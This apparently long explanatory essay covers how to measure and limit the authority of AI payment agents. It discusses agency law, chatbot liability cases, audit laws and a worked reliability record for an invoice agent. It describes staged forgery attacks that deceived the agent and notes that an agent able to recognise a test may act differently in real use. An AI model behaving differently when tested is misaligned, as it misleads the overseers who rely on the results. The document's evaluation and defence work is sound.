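A reliable firm could offer a guarantee instead of evidence. If every firm had to refund $200 for each wrong payment, the service would be worth $10,000 to clients whichever agent they got. At that price, a reliable firm would make $1,300 per client after refunds and an unreliable one $1,000, so reliability would be more profitable even if no one published a failure rate. Clients would still have to notice the wrong payments, and firms would need enough money to cover the refunds. Legal liability can have a similar effect when a firm offers no guarantee.

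### Actual and apparent authority

In agency law, an agent, traditionally a person such as a purchasing manager, acts on behalf of a principal and can commit the principal to contracts with third parties. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes it has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal communicated.

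Suppose the invoice company writes to its supplier that the agent now handles the account, and the agent then agrees to a 5% price rise. The company had instructed the agent to refer price changes to a manager, so the agent had no actual authority to accept the rise. But the supplier didn't know about the instruction, and if it could reasonably assume that whoever handles the account can agree prices, the ordinary rules for human agents would require the company to pay the higher price.

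Neither kind of authority depends on how well the agent does the job, so a company may have to honour a deal even if it never had any evidence that its agent could negotiate. Broad instructions increase this risk. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), drawing on the Restatement's illustrations, explains that a principal who grants wide discretion may regret it but still has to accept the agent's reasonable acts.

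The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a jury instruction for US federal courts, explains that an agent can't create apparent agency solely by its own acts. An email in which an AI agent claims the authority to agree prices therefore wouldn't be enough. An Agent Card that lists price negotiation as a skill might be enough, because the claim would come from the company that published the card. Training material from the New York State Bar Association (2020) adds that anyone who deals with an agent must make reasonable efforts to find out the actual scope of its authority. It is unclear how much effort a court would expect from a supplier that can't see the AI agent's settings.

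These rules may not apply directly to software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that an AI agent can't be an agent under common law, though some scholars disagree. One obstacle is that software doesn't agree to work under the principal's control, as a human agent does (*AI Agents and the Law*, 2025). Courts could reach much the same result by treating the AI system as a tool. The British law firm Cripps takes this view and argues that a company is bound by contract terms it uses an AI system to accept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also predicts that courts will treat such a system as its deployer's tool.

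The choice of legal theory matters most when an agent exceeds its permissions. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals trying to escape liability typically argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. The second argument fits less well if the agent is only a tool. It also does little to help a deployer with the scope gap, because the deployer, by definition, permitted everything in the gap.

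### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and later cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision about a company's chatbot, the Civil Resolution Tribunal didn't rely on agency law. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot's answer was that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,640.36 and applied for the reduction within days, but Air Canada refused.

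Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

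The decision is a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal academics, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether better-documented terms would have protected it. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas the invoice agent moves money.

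The decision rested on negligent misrepresentation. This matters for the scope gap because a company is liable on this ground only if it failed to take reasonable care, so good test results could help its defence. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot or how often it answered correctly.

A higher court has since reached a similar result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misleading commercial claims and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

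*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a case in which the Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result. A chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus, then offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court decided that this promise didn't express legal intent. One difference from Moffatt's case would also matter under apparent authority. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its own services, whereas a user of a general chatbot has little reason to think that the developer has authorised it to make bets.

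Amazon and Perplexity dispute whether an agent may enter a shop's website at all. Mondaq interprets the ruling to mean that the user's permission and the merchant's are separate forms of authority. None of these cases settles who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake with a payment it was authorised to make.

### When liability gives deployers a reason to measure

A company that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to find out how often the agent makes them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of liability. Under vicarious liability, a principal is liable for harm that its agent causes within the scope of their relationship. Negligent supervision is the principal's own failure to train or supervise the agent. Testing can reduce the harm in both cases, but evidence of careful testing is a defence only to a claim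 of negligence. Test records could also hurt a company that found a problem and ignored it. A company with no test records is also at risk, because a court may treat the failure to test as careless.

Contracts can move the loss away from whoever could have prevented it. In the blog post *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, Goryachev (2026) cites an insurance-industry report that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If the invoice company pays its vendor $2,000 a month, the cap is $24,000, less than half of a single misdirected $50,000 payment. The vendor then has less reason to test for such errors, even if it understands the agent better than the company does.

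The company can limit its own exposure in a similar way. If it tells suppliers that only a named manager can agree to new prices, a supplier can no longer reasonably rely on the agent's agreement. This is fair when the notice is clear, and suppliers learn what the agent may do. But it removes one of the company's reasons to test how well the agent negotiates.

Liability has no effect on harm that nobody notices or claims for. Suppose the agent applies a discount that was never on offer and underpays 1,000 suppliers by $15 each. If one in ten notices and claims the money, the company repays $1,500 and keeps $13,500. Even people who notice may give up, because a claim can take a long time. Moffatt's took fifteen months to produce a decision worth C$812.02. Liability gives companies the strongest reason to measure large, obvious errors, such as a missing $18,000 payment.

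### What insurers, certifiers and audit laws ask for

An insurer that covers agents' mistakes has to set a premium, so it has a reason to ask for failure rates and to charge more for untested permissions. If it charges every company the same, companies have less reason to measure failure rates than they would without insurance, because the insurer pays for the errors. Certifiers often don't examine failure rates. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a company could meet it without showing how often a particular agent pays the wrong supplier.

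The Illinois law, SB 315, is the strictest of the US audit laws, but it addresses a different problem. From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that make the most heavily trained models must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with their duties on catastrophic risk. This is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. To reach the damage threshold, the invoice agent would have to misdirect more than 20,000 payments of $50,000 in one incident. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted report, so the supplier could read the results, but they wouldn't concern the invoice company's agent. The law also creates no private right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

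Two new California laws could bring assessment closer to deployed agents. CIO Dive reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed AB 1405 and SB 813. From January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they assess the controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It doesn't itself require any company to commission an audit. The July version of SB 813 creates a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems in operation, including their reliability, but creates no liability merely for failing to meet those standards.

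The EU AI Act imposes duties on deployers, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Cooley, providers of certain high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, keep technical documentation and monitor the system after its release. Article 13 also requires them to tell deployers the level of accuracy they tested. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that only pays suppliers would probably fall outside it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

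| Scheme | What it examines | Whose system | What a counterparty receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Expected losses, if the insurer asks | The deployer's | At most, proof of a policy |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The applicant's | The certificate, if the company shows it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with duties on catastrophic risk | The largest model developers' | A summary and a redacted report |
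| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | A developer's or a deployer's | The auditor's registration details |
| California SB 813 | Reliability and safety in operation | A developer's or a deployer's | The published standards |
| EU AI Act | Safety and accuracy of high-risk systems | The provider's, with further duties for deployers | No general right to the test results |

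An AB 1405 report might still be useful to the supplier. The auditor must describe the audit's scope, anything within that scope that it didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence. The report goes to the company that commissioned it, but a supplier with enough bargaining power could ask for a copy before agreeing to deal with the agent.

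## What a defensible measure of demonstrated scope requires

The supplier would not learn from any of these schemes what work the company has tested its agent on, under what conditions, or how often the agent failed. The closest published model for such a record is a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that banks keep a "profile" of each agent they deploy. (Hsu was acting head of the US regulator of national banks and now works with MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks.) A profile is a claim that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. These details make the claim specific enough for a test to prove it wrong.

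The draft contains invented examples but no profile of a real agent, and it does not specify how many times to repeat a test. A company would have to add the counts and confidence bounds itself.

Suppose the invoice company withdraws the wider permissions and builds such a record from its daily work. For sixty working days, the agent drafts every payment and the clerk approves or corrects it. The company saves each draft before the clerk sees it, and a second employee later determines the correct payment.

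### Defining the work and the agent

The company first has to describe the work narrowly enough that results on some cases are good evidence about the others. For example, "paying invoices" is too broad, but "paying invoices under $2,000 that match a purchase order, to accounts already on file, up to 60 a day" is about right.

A defensible measure should also list what its description leaves out. In one example from Hsu and colleagues, an agent reviews a bank's alerts about possible money laundering. The claim covers two patterns of suspicious payments by retail customers, and the profile explicitly excludes sanctions evasion, terrorist financing, shell companies and laundering through trade. Without that list, a reader could easily assume that an agent tested on one kind of laundering can recognise the rest.

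The record must also identify the agent precisely, including its model version, harness, instructions, tools, login and the person responsible for it. It must cover supervision too, but a setting that requires approval doesn't show that reviewers read what they approve. Hsu and colleagues therefore classify an agent partly by its approval log. If reviewers take their time, edit some proposals and reject others, the agent counts as supervised. If they accept everything reflexively, it counts as an agent that does whole tasks alone and asks for help when unsure, even if its settings require approval.

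They also suggest planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking any that a reviewer approves. If the company plants 50 wrong payments and the clerk catches 30, it can estimate that the clerk would stop about 60% of the agent's errors. Staff may reasonably worry about how their employer will use the results, and Hsu and colleagues call for safeguards against punitive use.

### Choosing cases and defining failure

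Sixty days of live invoices supply the ordinary cases in the right proportions, although they miss anything that happens only at year-end. The company has to stage the rarer situations. Hsu and colleagues suggest failed tools, outdated data, conflicting instructions, hostile content, slow responses from the people who should take over, and tasks at or beyond the edge of the permission. If an agent with a $2,000 limit receives a $2,300 invoice, it should stop and ask, so paying the invoice would count as a failure even if the payment were correct.

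Before it sees any results, the company defines what counts as a failure and how serious each kind is. A wrong cost code might be minor, a wrong amount or a double payment serious, and a payment to someone other than the supplier critical. The company also sets the highest failure rate it will accept for each kind of work, because if it waited until it had the results, it could choose whatever rate the agent happened to achieve.

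The company can base the failure rate it accepts on the cost of mistakes. It pays 44 small invoices a day, or about 11,000 a year, and having a clerk check them costs $2 each, or $22,000 a year. If a serious error costs $50 to sort out, a failure rate of 0.5% would cost $2,750 a year, which the company can reasonably accept. For larger invoices, where one error can cost tens of thousands of dollars, it sets the limit at 0.1%, or about one wrong payment a year.

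Hsu and colleagues add "floors", conditions that an agent must meet however well it does on average. For example, the money-laundering agent must never invent a fact in a report. Floors stop a good average from concealing a serious fault, but they also depend on the number of runs. The draft's floor for a programming agent is "No attempted catastrophic action during the run", which almost any agent would meet in a short enough run.

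The company should limit how much a failure can cost, because it can't afford the number of error-free runs needed to show that a ruinous fraud is rare enough. If the company's bank refuses to send more than $60,000 a day on the agent's instructions, a day's loss can't exceed that even if the agent fails completely. A 48-hour hold on the first payment to any new account gives someone time to notice a fraud.

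The company then has to show that the cap and the hold work, which is much easier because they are simple, conventional software. Hsu and colleagues sort actions mainly by how hard they are to undo, from drafting a document to moving funds, and a hold makes a payment easier to undo. Neither a cap nor a hold helps if the agent discloses a confidential file. Where the company can't limit or reverse the harm, it may have to withhold the permission, even if the test results are good.

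### Counting results and testing separately for trouble

In the sixty days, the agent drafts 2,640 small payments and makes serious errors in 5 of them, an observed failure rate of 0.19%. The upper 95% confidence bound is 0.40%, which is below the company's 0.5% limit. The five errors involve five different suppliers, so they don't suggest a shared cause such as one supplier's unusual layout.

The company also runs some tests whose results it keeps out of this count:

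- **Repetition.** The agent processes 200 of the small invoices five times each. It gets 199 right every time and the other wrong twice.
- **Disturbed conditions.** The payment system stops responding halfway through 100 payments. The agent makes 2 of them twice, because it tries again without checking whether the first attempt succeeded.
- **Attacks.** Staff forge 40 small invoices in the names of real suppliers, and the agent approves 2. They also forge 40 requests to change a supplier's bank details, and it accepts 3.

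The company chose how many forgeries to include, so adding them to the ordinary invoices would produce a failure rate that doesn't describe any real period of work. The 3 successes in 40 show that an employee with a little ingenuity can deceive the agent. They don't predict how often a forger will succeed, because a real forger can resend a request that works and try something else when one fails.

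### The completed record

The main results and the company's decisions are:

| Work | Failures in ordinary cases | Upper bound | Limit set beforehand | Disturbances and attacks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices under $2,000 | 5 of 2,640 | 0.40% | 0.5% | 2 of 100 paid twice; 2 of 40 forgeries approved | Allow unsupervised, with conditions |
| Paying invoices from $2,000 to $50,000 | 1 of 300 | 1.6% | 0.1% | Not tested | Clerk approves each |
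| Applying credit notes | 0 of 60 | 4.9% | 0.5% | Not tested | Clerk approves each |
| Changing bank details | 0 of 15 | 18.1% | 0.1% | 3 of 40 forgeries accepted | Withdraw |

The record supports letting the agent pay small invoices unsupervised on two conditions. First, the payment system must reject a second payment for the same invoice, and the company should repeat the 100 disturbed payments to confirm that it does. Second, the agent must be unable to pay any account that is not already on file. With that restriction, the money for the two forged invoices would have gone to the real suppliers, who could return it. If the agent could also change the accounts on file, the money might have gone to the forger. The evidence for letting the agent pay invoices therefore depends on it not having permission to change those accounts.

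The agent may be very good at large invoices, but with one error in 300, its true failure rate could be as high as sixteen times the limit. At five large invoices a day, the company would need about 600 working days to collect enough error-free runs. A clerk can check those five for $10 a day, so there is little reason to hurry. Credit notes are similar in that the agent has made no errors on them but has handled too few.

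The agent correctly handled all 15 genuine requests to change bank details, but that is little reassurance because it also accepted three forged ones. It can still prepare the change for an employee, who phones the supplier on a number already on file to confirm it.

One overall score would hide nearly all of this. The agent got 3,182 of 3,195 cases right, or 99.6%, excluding repeated runs. A manager who saw only that figure would probably grant every permission in the table. Small ordinary invoices make up 83% of the cases, so they largely determine the score. If the company tested another 10,000 small ordinary invoices and their error rate stayed the same, the score would rise to 99.8%, but the agent would be just as easy to deceive. Hsu and colleagues reject a composite score for similar reasons and report each measure separately.

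Collecting this evidence costs money and delays useful work, so it is worthwhile only for a company with enough invoices. At $2 a check, the second employee's work costs about $6,000, and the clerk's continued checks of small invoices cost another $5,300. If the agent then fails at the upper bound of 0.40%, unsupervised payment saves the company about $19,800 a year, so it recovers the cost in about seven months. A company with a tenth as many invoices would need ten times as long to collect the same evidence and nearly six years to recover the cost. It would do better to keep its clerk, or to set a low spending cap and accept some errors.

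Supervised work can continue while the company gathers evidence, so the delay affects only the savings from removing the clerk. Some permissions need little testing. An agent that sorts incoming mail into folders can make many mistakes before anyone is worse off, and Hsu and colleagues would allow a low-risk agent's profile to draw only on existing documents and settings.

The easiest way to reduce the amount of testing is to remove permissions that the agent doesn't need. Babu (2026) tried this systematically in *AgentBetta*. After an agent completed a task, Babu reduced one part of its set-up, such as its tools, permissions or available text, and ran the task again. The result still passed in 56.41% of these trials. A single success without a permission doesn't show that the agent will never need it, but the company can start without it and restore it if there is a reason to. In Babu's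 design, the agent may request more authority but can't grant it to itself.

### When valid evidence stops applying

The record describes one agent under one set of conditions, so it needs to list the changes that would invalidate it. Hsu and colleagues include a change to the model or harness that could affect tested behaviour, a more consequential kind of action, and the removal of an important control. Their example profiles also expire after a month even if nothing has changed. The invoice company might add to its list a new accounting system, invoices in another currency, or a sharp rise in the share of new suppliers.

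*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, by the independent researcher Mehdi Shajari, turns this idea into a rule for setting permissions. Shajari distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. The 2,640 payments remain a valid record if the company starts trading in Japan, because they happened and the company scored them correctly. But they don't apply to Japanese invoices. In his scheme:

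1. The principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority.
2. The system selects the evidence that is both valid now and applicable to current conditions.
3. That evidence supports particular claims, such as "the agent gets fewer than 0.5% of small invoices wrong".
4. A policy converts the supported claims into the agent's current authority, which can never exceed the ceiling.

If Eₜ is all the evidence available at time t, and Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings, the evidence that counts is:

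E*ₜ = {e in Eₜ : e is valid at t and e applies to Xₜ}

When conditions change, some evidence may drop out of this set. The claims that relied on it lose their support, and the agent's authority shrinks even though nobody has changed the agent. Its authority can recover when the old conditions return or new evidence arrives.

Shajari tested the scheme in one simulated trading domain. The principal's ceiling was $30,000, and under normal conditions the policy let the agent place orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the simulated market entered a state that the evidence didn't cover, the system reduced the limit to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose practice trades. It restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal. Under a second, more tolerant policy, the same loss of evidence produced a $5,000 limit and left live trading in place. So even if everyone agrees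 about the evidence, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept.

These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules set sensible limits. Shajari, who has patents pending on the approach, designed both the system and the tests. He also supplied the market change directly, so the system didn't have to detect it. Detection may well be the hardest part for the invoice company, which gets no notice when forgers adopt a new method. Another gap, which Shajari acknowledges, is that an agent able to recognise a test may behave differently in real use. Its test results could then be valid and applicable but still misleading.

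Engineers already use a similar idea for automated vehicles. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents, with a hospital robot as its example. The robot may be physically able to cross a crowded corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. If it crosses anyway, the safety guarantees no longer hold, however well it can steer. When the robot leaves its domain, it should enter a "minimal risk condition", a safe state its designers planned beforehand. In a dim corridor, it may continue below a set speed.

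The invoice agent's safe state is to hold the payment and pass it to the clerk. The company could do this whenever the purchase-order database is unavailable. The comparison with vehicles is limited, because a car can usually detect rain, but an agent may not detect a forged invoice designed to look as if it belongs in its domain. Agents also take many more kinds of action than vehicles do, which is why Hsu and colleagues specify autonomy, actions and controls as well as the setting.

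Feng and colleagues propose a different limit in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An outside body would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment. The five levels are defined by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, a consultant and an approver, and at the highest, an observer who can only watch the agent and switch it off. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument that it behaves at the stated level and no higher, and the outside body would then run its own tests. A new tool or environment would require a renewal.

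Like the invoice record, a certificate applies to a fixed agent and stops being valid when the agent or its surroundings change. But the supplier would learn from an approver-level certificate only that the agent consults somebody when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, not how often it pays the wrong amount.

The essay's proposed test could supply some of that information. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts the tasks alone, and the tester then adds human involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The test might show that the invoice agent can handle small invoices alone but needs an approver for large ones, in which case one certificate for the whole agent would be too coarse. The test also measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate limits how independently it acts, so it is unclear which level Feng and colleagues would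 assign to an agent that often fails but never asks for help.

### Making the record hard to game

Once good results lead to permissions, people have a reason to produce them by any means. A company could choose easy invoices, reclassify failures as faults in the test, or try twenty versions of the agent and report the best. If the company independently tests twenty versions that each fail 5% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will complete 59 runs without an error.

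An outsider can make it harder for the company to game the test by getting the test plan before the test starts, including the definition of failure, the number of runs and the versions the company will try. The outsider can also draw the sample and keep some of the staged cases secret. Live invoices make it harder for the agent to detect a test, although it might still pick up signs that somebody reviews its drafts.

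Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of checking. At the first, the company compiles the profile from its documents and settings without running the agent. At the second, the company runs the tests itself, and at the third, a qualified independent assessor runs them. The profile's overall level is the lowest level of any of its parts, so a company can't call the whole profile verified if only its spending controls were independently verified. Each entry also lists its source, such as a measurement, a setting or the owner's statement. If a policy document describes the agent's access as read-only but the agent's login can also write, the profile must show the conflict.

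An outside check can also fail. The company probably pays the assessor and may prefer a lenient one, and Hsu and colleagues have not yet worked out who would qualify as an assessor or which conflicts of interest to forbid. Even an imperfect record has an advantage over a manager's unrecorded impression that the agent seems reliable, because after an incident somebody can compare the specific numbers in the record with what happened.

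### The comparison with hiring people

Companies routinely trust people on much less evidence. A company might hire an accounts clerk after two interviews and a call to her former employer. She may never have used its accounting system or dealt with its suppliers, and the company doesn't test her on 2,640 invoices first. Companies that hire this way mostly manage well enough. If they demand far more evidence for an agent than for a clerk who makes more mistakes, they may make more wrong payments and have higher costs.

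This is a serious objection, but employers often have more evidence about a new employee than an interview. A former employer may have watched her work for years, through good weeks and bad, and can report carelessness or dishonesty that a short test would miss. The nearest equivalent for an agent is another company's record of using the same version, which the invoice company usually can't see and which may no longer apply after the next update.

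Her employer also keeps learning about her after she starts. Shajari observes that new employees commonly begin with supervised, limited or reversible work and get more responsibility as they show good judgement. A clerk can also notice that an instruction seems odd and refuse it, even though she has the authority to carry it out. An agent sometimes does this too, but the company has less reason to expect it in an untested situation.

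Liability gives the clerk a personal reason to be careful and honest, since she could lose her job or professional standing, or go to prison for fraud. As Shajari points out, a company can build some of the controls on employees into software, for instance by requiring a second approval, but an agent has no career to protect. Its deployer's liability doesn't deter the agent. A faulty model update can also affect every company that uses the model on the same day, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a new rule harms her own work.

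Some of the differences between agents and employees favour agents. Agents don't get tired or steal to pay a debt, and a company can test one on thousands of invoices, a task that might make an employee quit. Since evidence about agents is easier to collect, it is reasonable to ask for more of it.

The comparison with people, like the invoice company's record, therefore supports giving agents authority in stages. It doesn't support the company's original decision, because a well-run accounts department wouldn't let a new clerk change a supplier's bank details and then pay $50,000 into the new account without a second person's approval. But the objection is right that agents and people should be held to the same standard, so the company should measure its clerk's error rate in the same way as the agent's. If she gets 1% of small invoices wrong, requiring the agent to get fewer than 0.1% wrong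 could keep her doing the work even when the agent is more accurate.

### What the company could show a supplier

A supplier needs only part of the record. The one waiting for $18,000 needs to know that a person approves every payment of that size, whom to contact if something goes wrong, and how the company handles changes to bank details. A supplier that sends small invoices could also receive the result relevant to it, which is 5 serious errors in 2,640 payments and a failure rate of up to 0.40%, along with the dates and conditions of the test, who checked it, and which changes would end its use. Neither supplier would see the agent's other permissions, its spending caps, the forged requests or anyone else's invoices.

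An independent assessor could read the full record on the company's premises and sign these extracts, so the company wouldn't have to hand over its logs. The company could also give each supplier a hash of the full record. The hash wouldn't reveal the contents, but in a dispute a court or auditor could use it to confirm that the company hadn't changed the record since. The assessor's signature matters more, because the hash wouldn't show that the record was accurate in the first place. One open question Hsu and colleagues list is which details can stay private without preventing others from verifying the findings.

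The supplier also has to know that the extract describes the agent it is dealing with. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an agent's credential refer to its profile. The supplier's software could then check that the profile is still in force and covers that agent. Otherwise, the supplier might rely on good results from an agent that the company has since replaced.

Even short extracts could expose too much if the company answered every question, because a forger could pose as several suppliers, ask about one limit after another and reconstruct the agent's permissions. The company can prevent most of this by giving each supplier a standard extract, limited to that supplier's own dealings. For bank details, it can describe the safeguard without mentioning that the agent accepted three forgeries. It can tell suppliers that an employee will phone the number on file before making any change. Honest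 suppliers will then know what to expect, and the information is of little use to a forger who can't answer that phone.
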